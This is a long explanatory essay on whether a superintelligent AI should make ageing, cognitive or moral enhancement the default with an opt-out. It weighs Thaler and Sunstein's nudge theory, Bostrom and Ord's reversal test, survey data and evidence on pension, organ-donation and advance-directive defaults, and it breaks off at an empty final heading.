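# Should a superintelligent AI make human enhancement the default, with a right to opt out?

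## What a default is, and what making enhancement the default would mean

A default is what happens to a person who makes no choice. An employer may enrol employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, or leave them out unless they sign up. Some countries treat all adults as willing organ donors after death unless they have objected. If someone builds an AI far more capable than any human, it might be able to stop people ageing or change how they think. If enhancement were the default, the AI would do this to everyone who had not refused. Whether that would be right depends partly on what defaults are and what their defenders have claimed for them.

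### Defaults, nudges and libertarian paternalism

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) defines a choice architect as anyone who organises the context in which other people decide. Their example is Carolyn, an invented director of school cafeterias, who learns that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent by changing where they are placed. People who design ballot papers and doctors who describe a patient's alternatives are also choice architects. Choice architecture is the arrangement these people produce, including the order of the options, the wording, the forms and the default. Thaler and Sunstein argue that no arrangement is neutral, since the food has to be placed somewhere.

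A nudge is any feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes what people do without removing an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", a condition that matters more as the stakes rise. They concede that putting sweets in an obscure corner means a little more effort for whoever wants them, and they count this as a nudge only while the effort stays small.

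Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, described how a default works in the 401(k), an American workplace savings plan. Under the usual opt-in design, a new employee receives information about the plan and a form, and joins only by completing the form. Under automatic enrolment, which is opt-out, the employee receives the same information and a notice that the employer will enrol anyone who does not decline. Many more people join early under automatic enrolment, but the employer has to choose a savings rate and investments for employees who do not respond. Making enhancement the default would likewise require choosing a particular treatment, a dose and a date.

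In organ donation, the same two rules are called explicit consent and presumed consent. Under explicit consent, as *Does changing defaults save lives* (2020) explains, the law presumes that citizens are not donors until they choose to be. Under presumed consent, it presumes that they are donors until they choose not to be. Thaler and Sunstein, the best-known advocates of automatic pension enrolment, oppose presumed consent. Readers often think they support it, and they complain about this in the preface to the 2021 edition of their book. Their opposition is a reason to hesitate before citing them in favour of making human enhancement the default.

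The doctrine behind this is libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may steer people towards what is better for them, provided that people can easily decline. Thaler and Sunstein based it on the claims that people do not reliably choose what is best for themselves and that an institution cannot avoid influencing the choice. An employer, for example, must decide what happens when an employee does not return a savings form, and that outcome need not be zero savings. They also hold that steering people does not coerce them as long as they can opt out.

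Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that in many areas people have no clear and stable preference for an institution to respect. Patients are far more likely to agree to a risky procedure when told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead, and the wording affects doctors too. It is hard to say which answer reflects the patient's real preference.

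Some starting point seems unavoidable, since some rule must apply to people who stay silent. But that is no reason to prefer any particular rule, including the more intrusive one. Thaler and Sunstein would prefer to choose by comparing costs and benefits. Where the planner knows too little to do that, they suggest adopting what most people would pick if they had to choose explicitly, making everyone choose, or adopting the rule that produces the fewest opt-outs. They admit that the majority's choice may itself depend on the default, which would make the first suggestion circular. Counting opt-outs works tolerably for pensions, because employees who notice they have been enrolled can leave, so staying is some evidence that they are content. It works badly for permanent changes, because people who come to regret one can no longer opt out.

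### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein changed their account of what makes a person better off between their 2003 article and their 2008 book. In the article, they wanted welfare measured "as objectively as possible", though they also appealed to what people would choose with complete information and enough willpower. In the book, they wrote that a paternalistic policy tries to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves".

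The difference may be slight when the planner is human, but it could be decisive when the planner is a superintelligent AI. If welfare is an objective quantity, an AI that understood human welfare better than any person would be the best judge of it, and it could attribute every disagreement to human error. Under the 2008 wording, the person chooses the goal, and the AI's greater knowledge matters only for how to reach it.

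Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compared good nudges to a GPS device, which has better information about the roads than the driver, though the driver still chooses the destination. His test is whether a nudge makes people better off by their own judgment, and he finds it easy to apply when they already know what they want. In one of his invented cases, Edna always meant to join her university's retirement plan but never got round to it, so automatic enrolment gives her what she wanted. The test is also easy to apply when people recognise their own weakness of will, as with a smoker who wants to quit.

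The test can't settle which default is better when the default itself produces the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with thin coverage and prefers it. Had she been enrolled in an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have preferred that, so either default passes the test. Sunstein concludes that the planner must then inquire into welfare directly, or find out what informed people select when they choose actively. The test still excludes any default that people dislike once they have it. But he admits that it is uncomfortable to let planners pass by changing what people want, and asks whether that is "a road to serfdom."

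### Enhancement and its border with therapy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), writers on the ethics of enhancement standardly use the word for a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. In simpler terms, an enhancement is a change to body or mind meant to improve on a person's healthy state. The usual examples include longer life, better memory and brighter mood. The words "meant to" matter because an intervention improves a particular trait, not the whole person, and extra decades of frailty might be no improvement at all.

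Philosophers disagree about where therapy ends and enhancement begins. The same ankle operation can treat an injured cyclist and enhance a healthy one, so the distinction has to be between uses of a technology, not between technologies. Some would define therapy as whatever the medical profession considers its business, but the profession has repeatedly expanded what it counts as such. Others hold that therapy restores the functioning that is normal for a human being of the patient's age and sex. Vaccines are a problem for that view, because they can raise resistance to disease above the normal level and hardly anyone wants to exclude them from medicine. The most common fix is to tie therapy to diagnosable disease, but that encourages people to define new diseases.

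A few authors abandon the distinction between treatment and enhancement. A book review from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes a definition that counts any biological or psychological change as enhancement if it raises a person's chances of a good life in their circumstances. The reviewer fairly objects that this definition includes sports training and moral teaching.

Whether treating ageing counts as therapy or enhancement is disputed. Keeping a seventy-year-old as robust as a twenty-year-old is enhancement if the standard is what is normal for one's age, but therapy if medicine classifies ageing as a disease. Doctors ordinarily need a competent adult's consent even for therapy, so classifying the treatment that way would not by itself permit anyone to give it to people who had not said whether they wanted it.

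### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Because the definition includes social skills, an AI that met it would presumably be as good at persuading people as at curing them. The definition doesn't specify the AI's aims, so a superintelligent AI that set the default would not necessarily be kind.

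No AI is superintelligent as of December 2026. The leading systems outperform most specialists in parts of mathematics and programming and can work for long stretches on their own, but they still fall short of competent professionals at much open-ended work. No existing treatment halts human ageing, either. Evidence about an enhancement default therefore has to come from analogous cases: savings plans, organ donor registers, fortified food, fluoridated water and vaccination. In these, institutions already act on people who have neither agreed nor objected.

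### Five rules for a new treatment

A government, or an AI acting with a government's authority, could apply any of five rules to a new treatment. The table lists them from the least pressure to be treated to the most.

| Rule | Person who stays silent | Person who says yes | Person who says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Goes without | Goes without | Goes without |
| Opt-in | Goes without | Receives it | Goes without |
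| Required choice | Must still answer | Receives it | Goes without |
| Opt-out | Receives it | Receives it | Goes without |
| Compulsory | Receives it | Receives it | Receives it |

Opt-in differs from a ban only for people who ask for enhancement, and opt-out differs from compulsion only for people who refuse it. An opt-out rule therefore leaves someone who objects unenhanced, as under opt-in, but someone who mislaid the notice or kept putting off the reply is enhanced, just as if enhancement were compulsory.

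Required choice, also called active or mandated choice, makes people answer yes or no, but it still needs a rule for those who don't answer. An authority might withhold a driving licence until they do. Or it might leave them unenhanced, in which case the underlying default is opt-in. Thaler and Sunstein argue that a planner who requires a choice is still being paternalistic, because many employees would rather not have to choose and the rule overrides that wish.

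### Two imagined cases

Suppose that a superintelligent AI has developed a safe treatment for ageing that holds a person's risk of death at a young adult's level. The AI sets a date for each person and gives the treatment on that date unless the person has refused. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a paper about when to build such an AI, assumes a very similar treatment. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If a yearly risk never changes, the average remaining lifetime is one divided by that risk. Bostrom uses 0.07 percent, which gives 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, compared with the 40 years he assumes for the average person today. People would still die from accidents and other external causes, which account for most deaths in the early twenties, and at that rate half of those treated would die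 within about a thousand years.

The other case is a permanent change to how a person thinks, such as expanding memory, steadying attention or making anger easier to control. The AI gives this cognitive change, too, to everyone who has not refused it.

Asking people whether they are better off by their own judgement is a more reliable test of the ageing treatment than of the cognitive one. Someone who has lived for three centuries can judge the ageing treatment with a mind it was never meant to redesign, whereas the cognitive treatment partly shapes the person who judges it. Mary's approval of her health plan was already weak evidence that she was better off, because she came to like the plan as a result of being put in it. The cognitive treatment could produce approval directly, and people would rate it highly even if all it did was make them easier to please.

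The question in these cases is whether a superintelligent AI may give either treatment to people who don't respond, when everyone is free to refuse. Whether it may compel anyone is a separate question. A person can think compulsory enhancement monstrous and still accept an opt-out rule, because nobody who objects receives the treatment. Another person can think it wrong to alter an adult's body because they didn't answer a letter, even if answering would have been easy. The answer also doesn't depend only on whether long life or a better memory is worth having, because a person may want both and still want to be asked.

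A default differs from compulsion only while refusing is easy. The burden of opting out is everything a person must spend, endure or give up to do so. If one word is enough, the burden is close to nothing and the default is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. If refusing takes a year of interviews or makes people lose their jobs, the policy is much closer to compulsion for those who object, even if it is still called opt-out. An AI that administered the enhancement would probably also handle the refusals.

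## The case for an opt-out default, and who has proposed one

Someone who wants enhancement to be the default can argue for it in four steps. Applied to the ageing treatment, they run as follows.

1. Once the treatment exists, some rule has to apply to people who say nothing.
2. The present rule, under which they go without, has no special authority merely because it is the present one.
3. Most people would choose the treatment if they thought about it.
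4. Anyone who would not choose it can still refuse.

The conclusion is that the AI should treat people who say nothing.

Defaults are hard to avoid. Sunstein points out in *Autonomy by Default* that they are everywhere, from printer settings to employment contracts. In the United States, employers may dismiss workers for any reason unless their contract provides otherwise, while some other legal systems start from the opposite rule. Even when people are required to choose, there has to be a fallback for those who don't. An opt-out rule can also leave people freer. Oregon and California register eligible residents to vote automatically, and poor children entitled to free school meals miss them when their parents have to sign up first.

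### The reversal test

The second step has the most philosophical work behind it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had much more reliable service than the rest, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one. Any single study of this sort has other possible explanations, as Bostrom and Ord admit, but there are many such studies.

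Bostrom and Ord test whether status quo bias also affects ethical judgements by reversing the question. Suppose someone thinks that lengthening healthy life would do more harm than good. Hardly anyone thinks that shortening it would do good. But a person who rejects both changes is claiming that the present length of life is better than anything a little longer or a little shorter, which would be quite a coincidence. That person owes an explanation, and without one, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. Their example is the US President's Council on Bioethics, whose 2004 report *Beyond Therapy* expressed many worries about much longer lives. The council then denied that it wanted shorter lives and that the present average was ideal, and dropped the subject.

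It is sometimes reasonable to leave a trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Evolution may well have settled on the best ratio of heart size to body size. But it is a worse guide to how long people should live or how much they should remember, because natural selection favours reproduction, whether or not it makes people happy. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue more generally that largely blind processes set our present traits, so it would be surprising if those traits were the best by our own values.

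A second version, the double reversal test, is for people who accept all this but worry about the costs or risks of changing. In it, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. To use invented numbers, the poison lowers a score of 100 to 90, and the therapy brings it back to 100. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and if nobody does anything the score will rise to 110. Surely people should not pour poison into the water to stay at 100. Yet a population at 110 with clean water is what enhancement would have produced if there had never been any poison. Bostrom and Ord suggest a similar test for ageing, in which people slow their ageing to offset an environmental hazard. When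 the hazard fades, they must decide whether to take up heavy smoking to keep their lifespans where they were.

The tests are good, but they don't prove enough to support the second step. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the simple test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. Someone could consistently think that an extra twenty years of life would be an improvement but that the extra thousand or more from the ageing treatment would not. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way for defenders of the present state to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. There may also be an opposite bias, towards progress. *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (2019) uses enhancement as its case study and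 suggests that status quo bias may matter less than its critics have claimed.

A bigger difficulty is that the tests concern the state people end up in, whereas a default determines who ends up there without having asked. Bostrom and Ord say they are judging consequences, and they leave room for moral limits on how anyone may bring them about. So a person can pass both tests and still want the AI to wait for people's consent before enhancing them.

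Perhaps the rule also applies in reverse. Defenders of opt-in reject both a ban and an opt-out default, so they too may owe an explanation for stopping between the two. They can answer that opt-in gives the treatment to everyone who asks for it without imposing it on anyone else.

### Does the bias show up in experiments?

Experiments are needed to show whether status quo bias shapes opinion about cognitive enhancement, and there is little direct evidence so far. In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014) argue that it probably does, together with other biases such as a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Their article is theoretical and proposes, but does not report, an experiment to test whether people change their minds after working through the reversal test. They also grant that a person who values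 the present state stably and on reflection isn't making a mistake.

Martín, Rueda and colleagues, in *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, come closer to a test. They gave Spanish speakers stories about invented interventions, including a safe drug that sharpens attention. In some versions a patient took the drug for a disorder, and in others a healthy professional took it hoping for a promotion. In one experiment, with 501 participants, the researchers also varied whether 10 to 20 percent, about half, or 80 to 90 percent of the people the intervention was meant for used it. The more common its use was, the more participants approved of healthy people using it, but approval of medical use did not rise. The effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.16, and it seemed to level off once about half the group were users. In another experiment the researchers varied only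 how many people could get the intervention, which had no detectable effect on approval.

So people judge enhancement partly by how common it is, which is consistent with status quo bias. But they may have had better reasons. Martín and colleagues mention that wide use could suggest that a drug is safe, or that taking it gives nobody an unfair advantage. The finding also makes it harder to justify a default by its later popularity. If approval rises as a practice spreads, an AI that enhanced most of the population could expect some approval for that reason alone.

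### How many people would say yes

The third step is a claim about what people want, and surveys give it modest support. *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,556 American adults conducted in October 2025. Each participant read about one technology for improving skin, resistance to respiratory infections, or memory and concentration. About 53 percent said they would adopt it. Describing the technology as taking people beyond typical levels, rather than restoring them to those levels, lowered willingness to adopt it by about five percentage points. Replacing a small risk of mild side effects with an equally small risk of severe ones had as large an effect.

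The survey then asked people who had turned down a health or productivity technology what would change their minds. They could name up to ten extra healthy years or a pay rise of up to 100 percent, or tick a box saying that no benefit would be enough. About 28 percent of everyone shown those technologies ticked the box. They objected to enhancement far more than to danger, and most did not want to stop others from adopting the technology.

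None of the technologies treated ageing, and all carried a 1 percent risk of side effects. A safe treatment that offered centuries of health might be much more popular, but the cognitive change might be less so. In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, participants were considerably more willing to accept methods that take effort than methods that don't, and *Bottom Up Ethics* describes earlier surveys in which people were more comfortable with bringing someone up to the norm than with taking someone above it.

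The third step also concerns what people would choose on reflection, and few of those surveyed had thought much about enhancement. About a third of the Americans had never heard of enhancement technologies. Reflection could raise or lower support. Human trials of treatments against ageing are under way, but Wohns (2025) notes in *Should Aging Be Treated?* that one can still ask whether ageing is a problem for medicine to solve at all.

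How large would the majority have to be? Suppose that a fraction *p* of the people who stay silent would want the treatment. Let *b* be the loss to a person who wanted it and didn't get it, and *h* the harm to a person who got it and didn't want it. Counting only these two mistakes, opt-out does better than opt-in when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

If silent people resemble the survey's respondents, *p* is 0.53, and opt-out wins only if *h*, the harm of treating someone against their wishes, is less than about 1.13 times *b*, the loss from leaving a willing person untreated. That may be about right for a pension, where either mistake costs some money and the employee can correct it. It looks wrong for a change to the body, because a willing person who stayed silent under opt-in can usually ask later, but an unwilling person can't undo a permanent change. If *p* were 0.95, the harm could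 be up to 19 times the loss, and the case for opt-out would be far stronger. The third step therefore needs a majority much larger than 53 percent.

Even if a large majority of people would use enhancement, they might not want it to be the default. Immordino and colleagues found that most people who would adopt a technology also favoured strict regulation of it, and concluded that private demand is an unreliable guide to how citizens want it governed.

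### Proposals for opt-out, nudges and compulsion

The fourth step lets people refuse, but the most detailed opt-out proposal would penalise those who do. In *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2021) propose an opt-out rule for moral enhancement, which combines moral education with biomedical treatment intended to make people behave better. Everyone would receive it unless they opted out. Those who did could lose tax reductions, retirement benefits and housing allowances, and would be at a disadvantage when applying for jobs in both government and private companies. Politicians who declined could become ineligible for certain posts. Rakić and Ćirković would have associations of ethicists whom citizens accept design the programme, rather than the state, because they fear totalitarianism.

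They argue that this "neither coerces nor nudges" people, because those who refuse could form communities with their own rules. The state would do little beyond running the police, courts and army. They cite the tribes of Montenegro, which managed their own affairs until the mid-nineteenth century, as evidence that such communities can work.

Rakić and Ćirković are right that their scheme isn't a nudge, but the reason is that it drastically changes people's economic incentives. Their claim about coercion is harder to accept. Rakić had earlier proposed rewarding people who opted in, and he and Ćirković now reject that plan partly because it puts pressure on everyone else. But a $1,000 fine for the unenhanced leaves the same gap between the two groups as a $1,000 bonus for the enhanced. Whether anyone could still refuse freely at such a price is a large, separate question. Either way, the four-step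 argument doesn't cover their scheme, because its fourth step assumes that refusal is cheap and they deliberately make it expensive.

Other philosophers would not allow people to opt out. Rakić and Ćirković report that Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have called for compulsory moral enhancement to reduce the risk of "ultimate harm", an event that would make worthwhile human life on this planet permanently impossible. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu defend a related restriction on freedom. They imagine a "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's mind and intervenes only when a person is about to commit murder, torture, rape or something equally grave. They say that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents something worse.

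If that reasoning works, it supports compulsion but does little to support a default, because the people most likely to do terrible things might well opt out, and one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. It also doesn't apply to the ageing treatment, since declining to stay young isn't an attack on anyone.

In *Ethical Transhumanism*, her doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Robinson (2021) argues that governments should use nudges to promote transhumanism, which she defines as the project of enhancing healthy lifespan, total lifespan and cognition. Organ donation is a key example of the nudging she has in mind. She thinks early efforts to influence public opinion could overcome people's attachment to the status quo. She warns that enforcing enhancement might do an injustice that would quickly overshadow its benefits.

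Robinson's defence of nudging is not by itself a defence of opt-out enhancement, because a default is only one kind of nudge, along with others such as reminders and well-designed leaflets. She also hopes that nudges will lead people to reflect more on their choices about enhancement, and a default that takes effect when someone ignores a letter is poorly suited to that.

The philosopher David Pearce has applied the language of defaults to dying. Cryonics is the freezing of people after legal death in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Cryothanasia means ending a person's life under controlled conditions so that the freezing can take place before old age has damaged the brain. In *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS*, an essay dated July 2026, Pearce writes that transhumanists favour "opt-in cryonics and opt-out cryothanasia" for ageing people who realise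 that they won't otherwise survive. But Pearce's earlier article in Immortalists Magazine, *DEATH DEFANGED* (2022), makes cryonics the opt-out and cryothanasia the opt-in. The later wording may be a slip, so it can't safely be treated as Pearce's settled view. The difference matters because opt-out cryonics would freeze the dead unless they had objected, much as presumed consent allows surgeons to take organs from the dead, whereas opt-out cryothanasia would, on its face, end the lives of people who had never asked for it.

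### Permission to touch a body

An employer who enrols a silent employee in a pension moves money between accounts, but an AI that treats a silent adult alters a living body, which ordinarily requires that person's permission. If permission is required here too, the second step fails, and leaving people alone is not just one possible default among several. An owner's failure to answer a note doesn't entitle a stranger to enter the house, and nobody has to show that keeping strangers out produces the best results on average. The same applies to bodies. This objection doesn't depend on the present human lifespan being ideal, so the reversal test can't refute it.

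Sunstein, though enthusiastic about defaults, comes close to saying the same. Two critics had argued that presumed consent to organ donation is wrong because it influences people without giving them reasons. He replies that this can't be the problem, since default printer settings do it too. If presumed consent is wrong, he says, it is because people should not lose parts of their bodies, even after death, without saying yes. He compares it to a rule under which the tax authority would give 1 percent of everyone's after-tax income to charity unless they objected. Strong majorities in the United States and several European countries dislike charitable giving by default. He also says that a free society may not record people as Christians or Democrats because they left a question blank.

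Most of Sunstein's examples take something from a person, often for somebody else's benefit. A defender of the ageing treatment could fairly say that it gives people something, and so belongs with free school meals and the right to vote. But a surgeon who removes an ugly mole while the patient is under anaesthetic for something else also gives the patient something, and the patient may have a complaint even if delighted with the result.

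A defender might attribute this reaction to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act. Caviola and colleagues give the example of parents who hesitate to vaccinate a child even though the disease is more dangerous. Ageing also harms people without their consent, so a great deal is at stake. But the reaction is a bias only if altering someone's body is morally no different from failing to alter it, and the two sides disagree about that.

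The better reply is that the permission rule has exceptions, as in emergency medicine. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient with severe bleeding without waiting for consent, because the patient can't answer, delay could be fatal, and nearly everyone would want the operation. They generally don't operate if they know the patient has refused. This looks much like an opt-out default, and it applies to living bodies.

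Most silent adults, however, are conscious. They are busy, or undecided, or haven't opened the letter, and the AI can ask them again tomorrow. A healthy thirty-year-old is very unlikely to die during another month of asking. The emergency argument is much stronger for a ninety-five-year-old with a failing heart who can't communicate, and it may well be right to treat that person. So the reply justifies treating some people who can't answer in time, but not a default for everyone, especially when a superintelligent AI could presumably speak to each person individually.

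Presumed consent to organ donation supports an enhancement default even less. It lets surgeons remove organs because a person didn't object, but by then that person is dead, cannot answer another letter, and won't have to live with the outcome. The enhancements also differ in whom they benefit. The ageing treatment is mainly for the person who receives it, whereas Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement chiefly to protect everyone else. That makes moral enhancement closer to Sunstein's charity example.

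| Default | Whose body it affects | When | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension enrolment | Nobody's | Deductions during working life, income in retirement | The employee |
| Organ donation | The donor's | After death | Patients who need a transplant |
| Ageing treatment | The recipient's | During life, from the date of treatment | Mainly the recipient |
| Cognitive change | The recipient's | During life, permanently | The recipient, and perhaps others |
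| Moral enhancement | The recipient's | During life | Largely other people |

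## Why people stay with a default, and how strongly it steers them

The case for an opt-out rule assumes that people who don't want the treatment will say so. Whether they would depends on why people stay with defaults, and psychologists usually give three reasons. Opting out takes effort. The default looks like a recommendation from whoever set it. People also measure gains and losses from the default, so leaving it feels like giving something up. An AI could remove nearly all the effort by letting people refuse with a word, but its reputation for being right would make the implied recommendation stronger.

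### Effort, recommendation and reference point

One way to isolate the effect of effort is to keep the default and make the alternative easier to choose. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test at two large American employers. Employees who wanted to join the pension plan normally had to choose a savings rate and investments. Quick Enrollment let them tick a box to join with a preset rate and investment mix instead. Within three months, participation among employees who had not previously joined rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, although the default was still to stay out. Employees may have taken the preset rate as advice, but rates of 2, 3 and 4 percent worked equally well, so the particular figure seems to have mattered little.

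The best evidence for the recommendation comes from doctors' offices. *Nudging toward vaccination*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in 30 American clinics that tested two ways of raising HPV vaccination, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. In some clinics, staff announced the vaccination as though parents had already agreed to it. In others, they opened a conversation about it. Announcements raised uptake compared with usual care, but conversations made no detectable difference. Parents could refuse in either case by speaking up, so effort probably doesn't explain the result. Awkwardness might, since contradicting a doctor is harder than answering a question. In a separate observational study, parents accepted vaccines more often when the doctor presumed agreement, but they were less satisfied with the visit.

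The reference point is the hardest of the three to isolate. Most of the Californian electricity customers whom Bostrom and Ord cite kept the service they had, but years with it may have shaped their tastes. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, avoided this problem by assigning the starting point at random. They gave 132 patients with incurable chest diseases an advance directive, a legal document stating the care a person wants if they become too ill to decide. One version already had an X beside care aimed at comfort, another had an X beside care aimed at extending life, and a third had no X. The researchers told patients that their version would be chosen at random, so the X was not a doctor's advice. To change it, a patient only had to cross it out and initial another line.

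The researchers analysed completed forms from 94 patients. Patients chose comfort 77 percent of the time when it was already marked on the form, 61 percent when nothing was marked, and 43 percent when life extension was marked. The design doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the reference point, because the marked option also came first on the page and some patients may still have taken the X as a hint.

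An investigator then telephoned the patients, explained the experiment, read their answers back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 who had returned forms wanted to reconsider, and neither changed the care they had asked for. Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about such care. These patients resemble Sunstein's Mary, who would have been content with whichever health plan she was given, though their choice could affect how they died.

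### How large the effect is

A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants between them. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion turns it into a ratio of odds:

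odds ratio = exp(π*d*/√3) = exp(1.81 × 0.68) ≈ 3.4.

If half of people would choose something under opt-in, the odds are 1 to 1. Under opt-out, the odds rise to 3.4 to 1, so 77 percent would end up with it, a gain of 27 percentage points. The same *d* produces a smaller gain when opinion is lopsided, with 10 percent rising to about 28 percent and 90 percent to about 97 percent.

Results varied widely around this average. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that the default backfired. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and when they operated as a recommendation or as the status quo. If that pattern holds, making refusal effortless would weaken the effect of an enhancement default but not eliminate it.

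Researchers have since argued over whether nudges work at all. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects from nudges of every kind and found an average *d* of 0.43. But journals publish successes more readily than failures, so an average of published results is probably too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias and got 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got between −0.01 and 0.08.

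In *Meaningless Means #1*, on the blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. Among the nudges of food choice, the largest effect came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions. The smallest came from listing a restaurant's vegetarian dishes in a separate section of the menu. Averaging those two effects doesn't predict the effect of a third nudge. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier's team treated this as the familiar point that results vary between studies. Simmons and colleagues answered that variation isn't the problem. If one structure is two storeys high and another is two metres high, the average of their heights is 2 with no variation, but that average is meaningless because the units differ.

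Later work hasn't settled the matter. After correcting for publication bias, *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (2025) put the average effect of a broad range of interventions, including nudges, at 0.063. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to about zero under one correction, which may overcorrect. Replication Index's 2026 reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, disputes the near-zero averages, noting that 91 percent of the observed effects were positive. The 2022 corrections assumed that true effects were spread symmetrically around their average, which required inferring many unpublished results in the wrong direction. A method without that assumption gave an average of 0.37 for the positive results, though the confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.60.

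Little of this is about defaults in particular. Maier and colleagues grouped them with other changes to how options are arranged. The average effect for that group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and the data were inconclusive about whether there was any effect. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their scepticism. Data Colada also discusses a well-known comparison in which nudges moved behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in academic papers but only 1.4 in government trials. The economists who made it excluded changes of default.

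The figure of 0.68 may well be inflated, since publication bias could affect studies of defaults too. Defaults still influence people, since some of the largest effects come from the payroll records of whole companies.

### Automatic pension enrolment

In a 2001 survey at a large American employer, 68 percent of employees felt they were saving too little. About 24 percent planned to save more in the near future, and 3 percent did. That same year, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a corporation that had started enrolling new employees in its savings plan automatically. Beshears and colleagues report that participation among employees with 3 to 15 months of service rose from 37 to 86 percent. At other large employers, the gain was 50 to 67 percentage points after six months and 31 to 34 points after three years. The gain shrank because employees who had to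 opt in kept joining.

Money had much less influence than the default. When an employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching employees' contributions, participation fell by 8 percentage points.

The default also affected how much people saved. One company first enrolled employees at 3 percent of pay and later at 6 percent, the lowest rate that earned the full employer contribution. Between 15 and 24 months after joining, 28 percent of employees under the first default were saving 3 percent, compared with only 4 percent under the second. The share saving 6 percent was 24 percent under the first default and 49 percent under the second. A default set too low can even reduce saving, because some people accept it when they would otherwise have chosen a higher rate. If enhancement worked the same way, many people would receive whatever dose the AI chose, including some who would have asked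 for a different one.

The long-run gain in savings is much smaller than the gain in participation. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, projections from each employee's first year suggest that it raised saving by 2.2 percent of income. Over five years the estimate drops to 1.8 percent, because employees under opt-in catch up. It drops to 1.5 percent after subtracting employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving early, and to 0.6 percent after also subtracting what they withdraw when they change jobs. Borrowing also offsets some of the saving. In Britain, Beshears and colleagues found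 that each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to unsecured debt.

Employees resisted the automatic increases more. At the five firms that used them, only 40 percent of employees still working there accepted the first one. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43 percent accepted the first, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85 percent, but it mostly counted people who had not yet opted out and whose first increase was not yet due. Acceptance was about 60 percent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, so the firms that Choi and colleagues studied may not be typical.

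Most of what weakened the pension default would not apply to a permanent treatment, because nobody could undo a finished change to the brain the way an employee can withdraw savings. People under an opt-in rule could still ask for the treatment later, and only those late requests would narrow the gap between opt-in and opt-out. The automatic increases are a better guide to a treatment that people had to renew, since someone who accepted the first dose by default might refuse a later one.

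### Vaccination appointments and end-of-life care

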